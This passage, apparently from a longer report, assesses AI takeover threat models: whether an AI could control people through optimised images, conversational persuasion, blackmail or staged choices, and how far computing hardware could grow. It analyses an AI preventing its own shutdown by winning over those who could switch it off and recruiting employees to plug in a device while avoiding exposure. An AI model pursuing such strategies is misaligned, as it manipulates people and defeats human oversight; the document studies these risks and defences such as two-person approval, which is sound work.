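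Some scientists hope to reach further into the brain. In an MIT press release that Medical Xpress (2019) republished, Bashivan said that a good model of the neurons involved in emotion could help to treat disorders. *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) describes pictures generated to excite computer models of the amygdala, a region that helps to process emotion. A picture that excites the model may not excite the real amygdala, and even if it did, that would not by itself make someone do anything in particular. A guard who became frightened, for example, might open the door or call the police.

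A model also has to match the brain it is meant to control. Based on the timings Gaziv and colleagues report, each monkey had to view images for a little under two hours before the researchers could fit their model. A person could easily look at a phone for that long, but fitting the model also required electrodes in the cortex. The researchers also couldn't find a single change that worked on any photograph, so they had to compute a new one for each. More data might not solve the problem. In a simulation where the model was fitted using a huge collection of images, control was still only about a fifth as precise as the model predicted.

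People also differ, though perhaps not enough to rule out a general method. *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (2023) describes a model that averages eight people's brain responses. Researchers used it to pick pictures for other viewers, whose responses matched the targets well. *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs* (2025) describes ambiguous images made so that different people see them differently, and reports that a small amount of data on someone's answers is enough to tune a model to that person. An attacker might therefore learn a good deal about how a person labels pictures without a brain scanner.

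Feedback on how the target responds would help an attacker most. In the experiments behind *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026), a computer showed a monkey a batch of pictures, measured how strongly a neuron fired at each, and used the pictures that drew the strongest response to design the next batch. For people, the nearest equivalent without surgery is the electroencephalogram (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp and is much less precise. *MindPilot* (2026) uses EEG signals to refine pictures while a person watches. In one test, the signals guided the computer towards an image that the participant had in mind. A separate test tried to shift people's emotions, but used the participants' own ratings to guide the pictures. A hostile system could not count on a guard to wear the electrodes or rate the pictures.

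An AI system that ran a popular website could use clicks instead. Weak effects take many responses to detect. An experimenter needs about 4,900 responses to distinguish, with reasonable confidence, a picture that makes people choose an option 52 per cent of the time from one that has no effect, compared with about 200 for a picture that produces 60 per cent. One person could never supply enough responses to test many pictures, but a website with 100 million users could test thousands in a day. This would find pictures that work slightly on the average user, which could help to sell things but would be of little help in getting past a particular guard.

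A strong exploit would be easy to recognise, since a single trial might reveal it. Finding one could be much harder, unless pictures that nearly work also have some effect. In that case, the system could keep improving its best picture, as the computer did with the monkeys' neurons.

### Why there may be more to find

Scientists don't understand many of the pathways in human psychology, and the weaknesses they do know about often came as a surprise. Few parents would have guessed before 1997 that a cartoon could send hundreds of children to hospital. Until 2023, most vision researchers thought that people were largely immune to small changes in a picture. Experiments with ordinary neural networks seemed to confirm this, and the weakness showed up only when someone used a better model. A superintelligence with far better models of the brain might find effects that today's methods miss, and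 we might not understand why a picture worked even if we could examine it.

Evolution gives some reason to doubt that a simple signal could produce obedience. People have always tried to manipulate one another, and anyone who obeyed every stranger with the right gesture or tone of voice would have left fewer descendants. But natural selection could remove only weaknesses that somebody was able to exploit, and our ancestors never had to resist a picture that a computer had optimised over millions of trials.

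The known surprises are also limited to seizures and mistakes about what is in a picture. Vision has to identify things within a fraction of a second, mostly from the light that reaches the eye, so changing that light can change what a person thinks they see. A decision to unlock a door also draws on memory, habit, a supervisor's instructions and the fear of losing a job. That gives an attacker more places to interfere, but any one false signal then has to overcome everything else the person knows.

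It therefore seems likely that a capable AI system could find new ways to bias what people see or feel, but much less likely that it could find a picture that makes a chosen person obey. Physics doesn't forbid such a picture, but there is no natural example that works on humans and no obvious way to build one from the experiments. If an AI system did succeed, people might have little time to respond. The Pokémon seizures led to new rules because doctors and officials could compare cases afterwards. They could do the same if a picture made a few people obey, unless the system used it on the doctors and officials first.

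## Controlling people through conversation and staged choices

A conversation gives an attacker more opportunities than a picture does, because it can go on for months and the attacker can hear objections and answer them. People sometimes talk one another into fraud, murder and joining cults, which suggests that this kind of control is possible. It is unclear how much further an AI system could go than the most persuasive people, and how reliably.

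### Persuasion, manipulation and control

Persuasion changes what people think or do by giving them reasons they can weigh. Manipulation bypasses their judgment, for example by deceiving them or frightening them into a hasty decision, and a mental exploit is an extreme form of manipulation. One person controls another if the second will reliably do what the first wants, even with strong reasons to refuse. Real cases often mix persuasion and manipulation. A charity that shows donors one hungry child is giving them a reason to donate, but it also knows that one child moves people more than a statistic about thousands.

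The kind of influence an AI takeover would need depends on the task. An AI system that wants someone to rent a warehouse could manage with ordinary persuasion or just money, and could keep asking people until one agreed. To win an election, it would have to sway perhaps a few per cent of voters while its rivals tried to persuade them otherwise.

Preventing its own shutdown is much harder for the system, because everyone who could switch it off has to leave it running. If 20 people have that power and the system can win over each of them with 90 per cent reliability, it will win over all 20 only about 12 per cent of the time. For a 90 per cent chance of winning them all over, it would need about 99.5 per cent reliability with each person, which is closer to control than to persuasion. The system could tolerate some refusals when keeping thousands of engineers at work in power stations and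 chip factories, but its influence would have to last for years.

### What makes an AI system persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 British adults and 19 language models. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement, discussed it with a model for about nine minutes, and rated it again. The statements covered 707 issues. The researchers compared the final ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

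Conversation with a model moved opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than a 200-word message written by the same model. Larger models tended to be more persuasive, but using ten times as much computation in training moved opinions only about 1.6 points further on a 100-point scale. The training that companies give a model afterwards mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, probably the same size, differed by 3.5 points.

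The most effective instruction was to offer facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for "Be as persuasive as you can". Some techniques from political psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than just telling the model to be persuasive. Personal data added less than half a point on average, even though the models knew a participant's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and in some versions also their age, gender and politics.

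To test whether a model could benefit from past attempts, the researchers also trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict which reply would change a person's mind most, and let it choose from at least 12 candidate replies at every turn. This added 2.3 points to the effect of two openly available models, but only about 0.6 points to that of the leading companies' models. It made the smaller of the two open models about as persuasive as a version of GPT-4o.

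More persuasive models and instructions tended to produce less accurate claims. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use information, the accurate share of its claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent. Lying probably wasn't what made it persuasive, though, because telling another model to invent facts did not make that model more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the most persuasive combination of everything they tried would move opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who started out opposed. That is a large effect for one political conversation, but it falls far short of making people obey.

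### AI against expert humans

An AI system could find a helper without superhuman persuasion, but the stronger scenarios would be easier to believe with it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading models with increasingly skilled human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. Participants did not know whether their partner was human. In the first three of four experiments, they each discussed one of ten British policy questions.

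The AI systems moved opinions by about 13 points, compared with 4.7 for ordinary people recruited online, 7.2 for the best performers in a persuasion tournament, and 6.9 for professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 real conversations. The researchers also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points. Among people who began by opposing the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a human, depending on the group.

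The debaters then spent about eight hours with a coaching tool. It let them practise against the AI system that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their past conversations. They improved only slightly, and the change could have been due to chance.

Slowing the AI systems down worked better. Normally they wrote 294 words almost instantly, while a debater took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI systems to roughly the debaters' speed and length, the systems lost their advantage over the coached debaters, and their checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. So the systems had probably won by supplying far more material, and there is no sign that they had found a hidden weakness in the mind.

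However, accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people who heard more false claims were barely more likely to think their partner had lied. Someone who believes 37 claims they cannot check is responding to reasons of a sort, but an attacker could choose those claims freely.

A fourth experiment measured action as well as opinion. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking either to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, the canvassers raised an extra 6.6 pence per person and the AI system an extra 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. This is good evidence that AI persuasion can change what people do. But giving some of an unexpected pound to children in need is a very easy request, so the result is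 little evidence of whether an employee could be persuaded to risk prison.

The effects also faded. When the researchers questioned people again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI systems' effect among those who replied had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' from 7.3 to an undetectable 0.4. After about four and a half months, neither the AI system nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

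### Steering choices without argument

An attacker may be able to steer people by controlling the results of their choices, without arguing with them. In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) trained a neural network on records of people playing a simple game to predict a player's next choice. They then trained a second program, by trial and error, to steer this simulated player's choices, before testing it on real people.

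In the first game, players repeatedly chose one of two squares and saw a smiley face whenever they earned a cent. Before each choice, the program secretly set whether each square would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 payments to each, so neither square was better overall. Even so, 157 people chose the square the program was steering them towards 70 per cent of the time. The program assigned payments to that square until the player settled on it, then used up the other square's payments when the player was unlikely to choose it and receive them.

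In the second game, players had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program raised the average number of mistakes in 350 turns from 9.5 to 11.7 by reordering the shapes. It received no information about how the individual was playing.

The third game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program decided how much to give back. A version trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first and sharply cut its repayments once it had gained the player's trust. Another version, trained to be fair, used the same kind of influence to even out the two sides' earnings.

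In CSIRO's *AIs influence on human decision making* (2021), Dezfouli calls the research theoretical but its implications "potentially quite staggering". The trust game is the most worrying of the three, because the program learned a basic confidence trick without anyone teaching it. But the players had very little to lose, and the program controlled all their sources of information, whereas an employee deciding whether to unlock a server room can phone a colleague.

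The method also needs a good imitation of the people it will face. The program steered its imitation player 76.4 per cent of the time, slightly more often than it steered real people. When Dezfouli and colleagues tested a program that had practised against a standard learning algorithm, it steered the imitation player only 58.1 per cent of the time. Predicting which of two squares someone will choose is also much easier than predicting how they will react to a request to betray their employer.

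### Delusions and dependence after long chatbot use

The persuasion experiments lasted minutes, but some people talk to chatbots for hours a day. By 2026 doctors had described patients whose psychosis (a loss of contact with reality) began or worsened during heavy chatbot use. Many had delusions, which are false beliefs held despite strong evidence. Journalists often call this "AI psychosis", but it is not an established diagnosis, according to *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use language models.

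Researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee searched health records from December 2022 to April 2026 for words such as "ChatGPT". According to Kommersant's *Как прошло исследование о влиянии ИИ на психику* (2026), they examined 73 patients and judged that a chatbot had made matters worse for 28 of them. Those 28 were 0.013 per cent of everyone who received psychiatric care at the centre, or about 1 in 7,700. In 18 cases the chatbot reinforced ideas that were already distorted, in six it became the object of the delusion, in three it seemed to trigger symptoms in a previously healthy person, and in one it helped to build the delusion. The search could find only patients whose doctors had mentioned AI, so it probably missed some.

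Seventeen of the 28 were having their first episode of psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real*, reports a suggestion that first-episode patients may be especially vulnerable. That may be right, but Kommersant's *Исследователи в США описали влияние чат-ботов на развитие ИИ-психоза* (2026) notes that the 28 were also younger than the other patients. Psychosis often first appears in young adults, who may also use chatbots more, so the pattern could arise even if chatbots had no special effect on first episodes.

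*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* cites a different kind of estimate, an OpenAI figure that 0.07 per cent of its weekly users, about 560,000 of 800 million people, show signs of psychosis or mania each week. The figure comes from automated analysis that nobody outside the company has peer-reviewed. It also doesn't show how many of these people were ill because of the chatbot, since some people in any group that large will be psychotic or manic in a given week.

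*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real chatbot conversations, found signs that the chatbot had distorted the user's view of reality in 0.048 per cent of conversations and the user's actions in 0.018 per cent. At the same rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 18,000 with signs of distorted actions. The users in these conversations are not necessarily mentally ill.

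Researchers have not shown that chatbots cause delusions. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's flattery and false statements to produce delusions. This is plausible, but according to *Characterizing the spiral*, no reported case has established a causal link. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found seven articles on AI psychosis, six of them conceptual.

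Delusions can also begin before heavy chatbot use, which makes it harder to tell whether the chatbot caused them. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who spent most evenings with a chatbot while his treatment was failing. Before his chatbot use escalated, he already believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. The study excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so the sample can suggest how delusions develop but not how often. Researchers would learn more about cause by following people from before they became heavy users and comparing them with similar people who never became heavy users.

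The evidence on dependence is thinner. *Исследование* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes a review by researchers at Northeastern University London and King's College London. The researchers conclude that emotional relationships with chatbots can lead to an attachment resembling addiction, because the chatbot seems empathetic but the relationship is one-sided. The article gives no estimate of how many users this affects.

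These cases matter to the takeover argument because they suggest that weeks of conversation may change a few people much more than a nine-minute debate. However, in most of the Vanderbilt cases the chatbot reinforced ideas the patient already had, whereas an attacker would need to implant a specific idea. People in psychosis would also make poor accomplices because they may act unpredictably, and their families and doctors often notice that something is wrong.

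### Why the effects could become much stronger

None of the experiments tested what a determined superintelligence could do with plenty of time. The personal data in the political study, for instance, covered only participants' opinions and basic facts about their lives. An AI system that had read someone's private messages might know about gambling debts, an affair or a sick child. Such knowledge would do little to change the person's view on a policy issue like rail fares, but it could be very useful for bribery or blackmail.

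A system that can talk to millions of people at once could also search for the few who are already inclined to help. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who needed money, offered secrets to the Soviet Union on his own initiative. He betrayed many of the agency's sources before his arrest in 1994. One person in the right position can do enormous damage, so the most persuadable person in an organisation may matter more than the average one.

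Average effects can hide such people. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little, or that most people hardly moved and a few changed their minds completely. The difference may not matter much in an election, but an attacker looking for one accomplice would much prefer the second case.

The system could also learn from its failures. A human fraudster might remember a few hundred victims, while copies of an AI system could share the details of every conversation. The reward model in the 2025 study improved persuasion using about 56,000 conversations, which a popular chatbot might have in a few minutes. And if an attacker could build accurate imitations of people, as Dezfouli and colleagues did for simple games, it could practise on them without risking exposure.

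### Why there may be a ceiling

The measured gains are modest, and they do not suggest that obedience is close. At 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation, a model that moved opinions by 10 points would need 25 such increases to reach 50 through added computation alone, far more than anyone could supply. Better training methods might get there faster, and the trend might not stay linear, but Hackenburg and colleagues note that influential theories of communication predict hard psychological limits to persuasion.

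The best conditions for persuasion are also hard to arrange. The participants in these experiments had agreed to talk, and the researchers paid them. Outside a study, people ignore messages, lose interest or stop replying. They may also resist more when a request could have serious consequences, such as a request to disable an alarm at work, and none of these experiments tested a request like that.

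Fading effects would make it very hard to keep engineers obedient for years, but they don't matter if the system only needs someone to press a button once. The system might also renew its influence by talking to the person every day. Researchers don't yet know whether repeated conversations would build on one another or people would tire of them.

Chaos theory gives one reason why individuals are hard to predict, but an AI system can change course during a conversation if the person becomes suspicious. It can't do so once the person has left to ask someone else for advice. Friends, relatives and colleagues are probably most people's best protection against manipulation, which is why confidence tricksters and cult leaders so often tell their victims to keep things secret.

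### Three hundred attempts

Suppose an AI system needs one employee of a large laboratory to plug in a device, and it tries to persuade 300 of them, with a 1 per cent chance of success each time. If the result of one attempt doesn't affect the others, the chance that all 300 fail is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 per cent. The system has about a 95 per cent chance of persuading at least one employee, even though each attempt is very likely to fail.

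But employees talk to one another. Suppose 5 per cent of the people who refuse report the attempt, and the first report ends the campaign. Each attempt then has a 1 per cent chance of success and about a 5 per cent chance of exposure. The system's chance of succeeding before anyone exposes it is about 17 per cent, and thousands more employees to try would barely raise it. If only 1 per cent of those who refused reported the attempt, its chance would be about 50 per cent.

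A warning can help even if it doesn't end the campaign. Suppose one goes out after 30 attempts and cuts the chance of persuading each remaining employee by a factor of ten. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts then falls from 95 to about 44 per cent.

Even when nobody reports anything, the attempts may also not be independent, because they may all depend on the same uncertain method. For example, there may be a 50 per cent chance that the method works on 2 per cent of people and a 50 per cent chance that it works on nobody. A single attempt still has a 1 per cent chance of success, but 300 attempts have slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of at least one success. In the extreme case, there is a 1 per cent chance that the method works on everyone and a 99 per cent chance that it works on nobody, so 300 attempts are no more likely to succeed than one. The extreme case may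 be closer to the truth for a mental exploit that nobody has seen work.

Organisations can lower an attacker's chance of success by requiring two people to approve anything dangerous. If the system has to persuade each of them separately, its chance with any pair is 1 in 10,000, and trying 300 pairs gives it only about a 3 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule protects less well if the first person, once persuaded, can persuade the second, since people trust a colleague more than a stranger.

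An attacker could try to avoid warnings by approaching all 300 people in the same minute, or by telling them different stories, such as a job offer, a romance or a fake charity, so that nobody connects the reports. But a system that makes every attempt at once can't use early failures to improve later attempts, and one that uses 300 different stories learns less from each. Anyone who agreed would also have to keep quiet until the task was done, while colleagues might already be comparing the messages they had turned down.

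## How much faster computing hardware could become

Better hardware would let an AI system run more copies of itself, or do more planning while people were still deciding how to respond. Computers vastly more efficient than today's are physically possible, but someone would have to manufacture them, and the highest theoretical limits apply to machines that nobody knows how to build.

### The energy needed to erase a bit

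In 1961 the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued that a computer has to give off heat whenever it erases information. Suppose a memory cell holds one bit, either 0 or 1, and the computer resets it to 0 whatever it held before. The cell had two possible states and now has one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, the total number of possible states can't fall, so the surroundings must gain some to make up for the loss. They gain them as random motion of atoms, which is heat. The minimum heat for each bit is kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A computer that erased a billion trillion bits every second would have to give off at least 2.9 watts.

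Cooling the computer doesn't avoid the limit. Erasing a bit at 0.015 kelvins releases 20,000 times less heat than at room temperature, but even a perfect refrigerator needs about 20,000 joules of work to move each joule of that heat up to room temperature. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), a polemic about the heat that computing produces, makes this point correctly.

Real machines use much more energy than the minimum. *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* (2026) explains that a system can reach the minimum only by staying in equilibrium throughout, so any computation that finishes in a finite time uses more energy. In the experiment reported in *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025), a cell of the type used in ordinary computer memory did not reach the minimum even when the researchers erased it extremely slowly,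 because they could not start it in thermal equilibrium.

### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Besides Landauer's limit, which concerns the energy a computer uses up, there is a limit on speed set by the energy it contains. Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin proved in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution* that a physical system with average energy E above its lowest possible energy needs a time of at least h/4E to change into a clearly distinguishable state, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds. Each step of a computation involves such a change, so a computer can perform at most 4E/h operations per second. One joule allows about 6 × 10³³ operations per second, whether the computer divides it among many slow components or concentrates it in a few fast ones.

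Seth Lloyd, in *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, applied this to a one-kilogram computer with a volume of one litre. By Einstein's formula E = mc², a kilogram contains 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which allows about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second.

The figure has no engineering meaning, because the computer would have to convert all its matter into energy and still control every part of it. Lloyd calculates that its memory would be a plasma at roughly a billion degrees, which he compares to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if only one operation in 10 billion went wrong, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output.

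Lloyd also estimates that a kilogram of ordinary matter storing one bit on each atomic nucleus could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations per second. But if each operation erased one bit, the machine would give off about 170 times as much power as the Earth receives from the Sun. Landauer's limit would therefore restrict such a computer's speed long before the Margolus-Levitin limit did, unless the computer erased almost no bits.

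### How far a current chip is from the limit

NVIDIA, the leading designer of AI chips, says that a data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin chips, which began shipping in 2026, draws 100 megawatts and can perform 1.4 × 10²¹ operations per second on 4-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses about 7 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, including its share of the cooling and networking. This is about the minimum energy needed to erase 25 million bits.

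To work out the remaining gap, we have to assume how many bits each operation erases. An operation that takes in two 4-bit numbers and keeps only a 4-bit answer erases at least four bits if the inputs aren't stored elsewhere. If we allow one more bit for intermediate steps, the total is five, and the chip could in theory become about 5 million times more efficient.

Ordinary circuits erase much more than that because they discard information at each intermediate step. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimate in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that even an efficient chip would need to switch between 30 and 3,000 transistors for every 4-bit operation. If each switch erased one bit, the possible improvement would be much smaller.

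| Bits erased per operation | Minimum energy per operation (joules) | Possible improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ | 5 million times |
| 30 | 8.6 × 10⁻²⁰ | 830,000 times |
| 300 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 83,000 times |
| 3,000 | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 8,300 times |

The number of bits also depends on the data and how the computer stores it. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) finds that a number's least significant digits add a lot to the minimum energy needed to train a simple model, because they are close to random. So an estimate of how far computers are from Landauer's limit means little without the assumption behind it.

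### What conventional chips could reach

Ho and colleagues ask the more practical question of how efficient today's type of chip could become. Almost all processors use a technology called CMOS, in which tiny electrical switches store charge and then lose most of its energy as heat. A switch operating at Landauer's minimum would be too unreliable to use, so Ho and colleagues assume that each switch needs between 3 × 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹⁸ joules, roughly 10 to 350 times the minimum.

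The wires between the switches may matter even more. Charging a wire takes energy in proportion to its length and to the square of the voltage. Ho and colleagues assume that the voltage could fall from about 0.7 volts to somewhere between 0.1 and 0.6, and that wires could become shorter as transistors shrink. Thousands of random samples from these ranges give a central estimate of 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, about 207 times the efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, the leading AI chip when they wrote. The estimate could be off by about a factor of five in either direction, so an improvement of 40 times or 1,000 times would not be surprising. The central estimate is about 340 times the efficiency of the whole Rubin data centre.

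The estimate applies only to digital chips that run near room temperature, keep memory separate from processing, and contain no engineered nanomaterials such as carbon nanotubes. It also assumes that chips will continue to waste the energy stored in their switches and wires.

Energy efficiency affects cost as well as heat. In 2023 an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. If the chips had been free, computing would have been only about 11 times cheaper. Any further fall in cost would have required cheaper power or more efficient chips.

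Faster arithmetic doesn't always help, because a chip also has to fetch the numbers it works on. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, fetching one bit from a computer's main memory takes over 30 times as much energy as a 16-bit calculation. *The World Model Planning Accelerator (WMPA)* (2026) explains a standard way to tell whether arithmetic or memory is limiting a program's speed. Each second, a Rubin chip can perform 35 million billion 4-bit operations but read only 19.2 trillion bytes from its memory. Its arithmetic units sit idle some of the time if a program performs fewer than about 1,800 operations on each byte it reads.

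Better memory and communication can therefore speed up AI without faster arithmetic. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of findings from a research group that tracks AI trends, reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Davidson's estimate of the room for growth

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) estimate the combined effect of better chips and more chips in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?*, which they wrote for the research organisation Forethought and call a "rough research note". They also consider better software, but most of their hardware estimates don't depend on it.

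The estimated improvement from better chips is about 100 times within the present technology, based on the Ho study, and about a million times if engineers could approach Landauer's limit. The larger estimate assumes 8-bit numbers, 10 erased bits per operation and chips that now perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. If each operation had to erase 1,000 bits instead, the possible improvement would fall to about 10,000 times.

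To estimate the gain from running more chips, they assume that AI uses between 0.1 and 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity and that this share could grow 100-fold. They also suppose that solar power could multiply the energy people capture by 3,000. Together, these increases would give AI about 300,000 times as much power. Collecting all the Sun's output in space would add another factor of about a billion.

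Even without the solar collectors in space, a millionfold improvement in chips and a 300,000-fold increase in power would multiply computing by hundreds of billions. But that much power is 3,000 times humanity's present energy use, or about a third of all the sunlight that reaches the Earth. No solar panel on the market turns even a third of the light that falls on it into electricity, so panels covering the entire planet, oceans included, would still not supply enough. Davidson and colleagues deliberately ignore regulation and other human constraints, and they say that progress could slow long before it reached physical limits. Their figures are useful as a ceiling but are a poor guide to what anyone could do in a decade.

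### Is the brain already close to the limit?

If the human brain is a very inefficient computer, AI hardware might greatly surpass it soon after catching up. Eliezer Yudkowsky has estimated that the brain's energy efficiency is about a million times below the limit. Jacob Cannell argues in the essay *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within a factor of about ten of the limits for a conventional computer of its size. If he is right, building an AI system that matched the brain would use up most of the available hardware improvements, leaving little room for a sudden leap afterwards.

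By Cannell's figures, a switch that uses only the Landauer minimum energy is wrong almost half the time. Using five times as much energy cuts the error rate to 1 per cent, and using about 50 times as much makes errors negligible. He then models the brain's wiring as a chain of segments, each about a nanometre long, and assumes that passing a signal along each segment takes the minimum energy for one bit. He estimates that the wiring needs about 1 watt on this basis, and that the synapses, the junctions where neurons combine signals, need up to 1 watt more. The brain uses about 10 watts in total, so by this estimate it could not use much less energy for the same work.

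Cannell applies similar reasoning to the brain's speed. Neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, and a computer chip's clock runs around a million times faster. But a brain of the same design running at that speed would need about 10 megawatts, and if it were the same size it would become hotter than the surface of the Sun. He thinks the brain is slow because that lets it keep a huge memory in constant use on very little power.

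*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on LessWrong, accuses Cannell of confusing physics with engineering. Representing a bit reliably does take more energy than kT ln 2, but a machine could in principle recover all but kT ln 2 when it erased the bit. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using any. Cannell also assumed that synapses must multiply signals in a noisy, analogue way, but a digital circuit could in theory do an equivalent 8-bit multiplication with less than a ten-thousandth of the energy.

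Cannell answered that he had been discussing only conventional computers, which do throw this energy away. He agreed that he should be more careful to say "limits for conventional computation". A limit on conventional computers is much less reassuring if the worry is that AI will invent new types of machine that could avoid it.

A prize contest for technical criticism then exposed a more serious problem with Cannell's model of wires. According to *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony*, Steven Byrnes, one of the winners, objected that when the voltage at one end of a short wire rises slowly enough, it rises along the whole wire at once. The wire doesn't copy the bit from one segment to the next, so there is no reason to count energy for each copy. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chip study, suggested testing Cannell's minimum energy against a real cable. A contestant calculated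 that 100 metres of a commercial coaxial cable could carry data for less than a hundredth of the energy per millimetre that Cannell's model required. The contest's organiser, who described himself as a layman, had been very sympathetic to Cannell but became "much more skeptical", though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible.

The critics seem right that Cannell has not found a physical limit. His engineering conclusion, that graphics chips were only 10 to 100 times short of their practical limits, is harder to dismiss because it is not far from Ho and colleagues' central estimate. But even if nothing could beat the efficiency of the 10-watt brain, we would learn little about how powerful an AI system could be if it used more than 10 watts. A 100-megawatt data centre uses as much power as 10 million brains. Cannell himself expects that computers as efficient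 as the brain could eventually support up to a trillion human-scale AI systems, and he doubts only that they would arrive suddenly.

### Reversible and quantum computers

Reversible computers could use less energy per operation than Landauer's limit by not erasing information. An ordinary AND gate takes two bits and outputs 1 only if both are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three inputs. A Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing this information. It takes three bits, passes the first two through unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it ends as the AND of the other two, and running the gate a second time restores the original three bits.

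Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can carry out any calculation in this way. The simplest method is to calculate the answer while keeping every intermediate result, copy the answer, and then run the whole calculation backwards to clear the memory. This roughly doubles the number of steps and can take a lot of memory. The circuits also usually have to run slowly, because they must move charge gently to recover its energy. If chips waste a tenth as much energy per operation but run at a tenth of the speed, doing the same work in the same time takes ten times as many chips. That isn't worthwhile while chips cost far more than the electricity to run them, but it could be if power were scarce and chips were cheap.

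Lloyd notes that engineers have built reversible circuits that waste considerably less energy than ordinary ones. Cannell said in the debate that almost nobody was working on them, and *Energy-Time-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Thermodynamic Computing* still classed reversible computing as an emerging technology in 2026.

Quantum computers could bring much larger gains, but only on certain problems. They store information in qubits, which can be in a combination of 0 and 1, and a well-designed program makes the wrong answers cancel out. The best known quantum method for factoring large numbers is vastly faster than any known ordinary method. To search through possibilities without clues, a quantum computer needs roughly the square root of the usual number of steps, so searching a trillion possibilities takes about a million steps. Today's AI systems mostly multiply large tables of numbers, and the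 time needed to load that data into a quantum computer would offset much of any speedup.

Errors are the main obstacle to quantum computing. In December 2024 Google announced a 105-qubit chip that made fewer errors when it used more qubits to protect each piece of information. In 2025 the Google researcher Craig Gidney estimated that breaking a common form of encryption would take slightly under a million qubits. A machine that large could help an AI system read encrypted messages, but it would not make the system think faster in general. The Rubin chips that companies are buying for AI in 2026 are conventional.

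### Factories, power and time

At the past rate of improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), it would take about 17 years to achieve the 340-fold improvement over Rubin that is still possible by the Ho study's estimate, and about 46 years to achieve a 5-million-fold one. A superintelligence might do the design work much faster, but it would still have to test new materials and make the chips in large numbers before they changed much. Processing a batch of advanced chips takes about three months even in a working factory.

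The supply chain for AI chips is also narrow. A single company in Taiwan makes almost all of them, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. Epoch AI also found that the four largest designers of AI chips used over 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, which left little spare capacity to switch to AI. During the argument over the brain, one critic told Cannell that an AI system could "just make more GPUs". Cannell answered that even a tenfold increase would take time. New computing capacity has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about two and a half years, which is extraordinarily fast for heavy industry but slow compared with a takeover lasting weeks.

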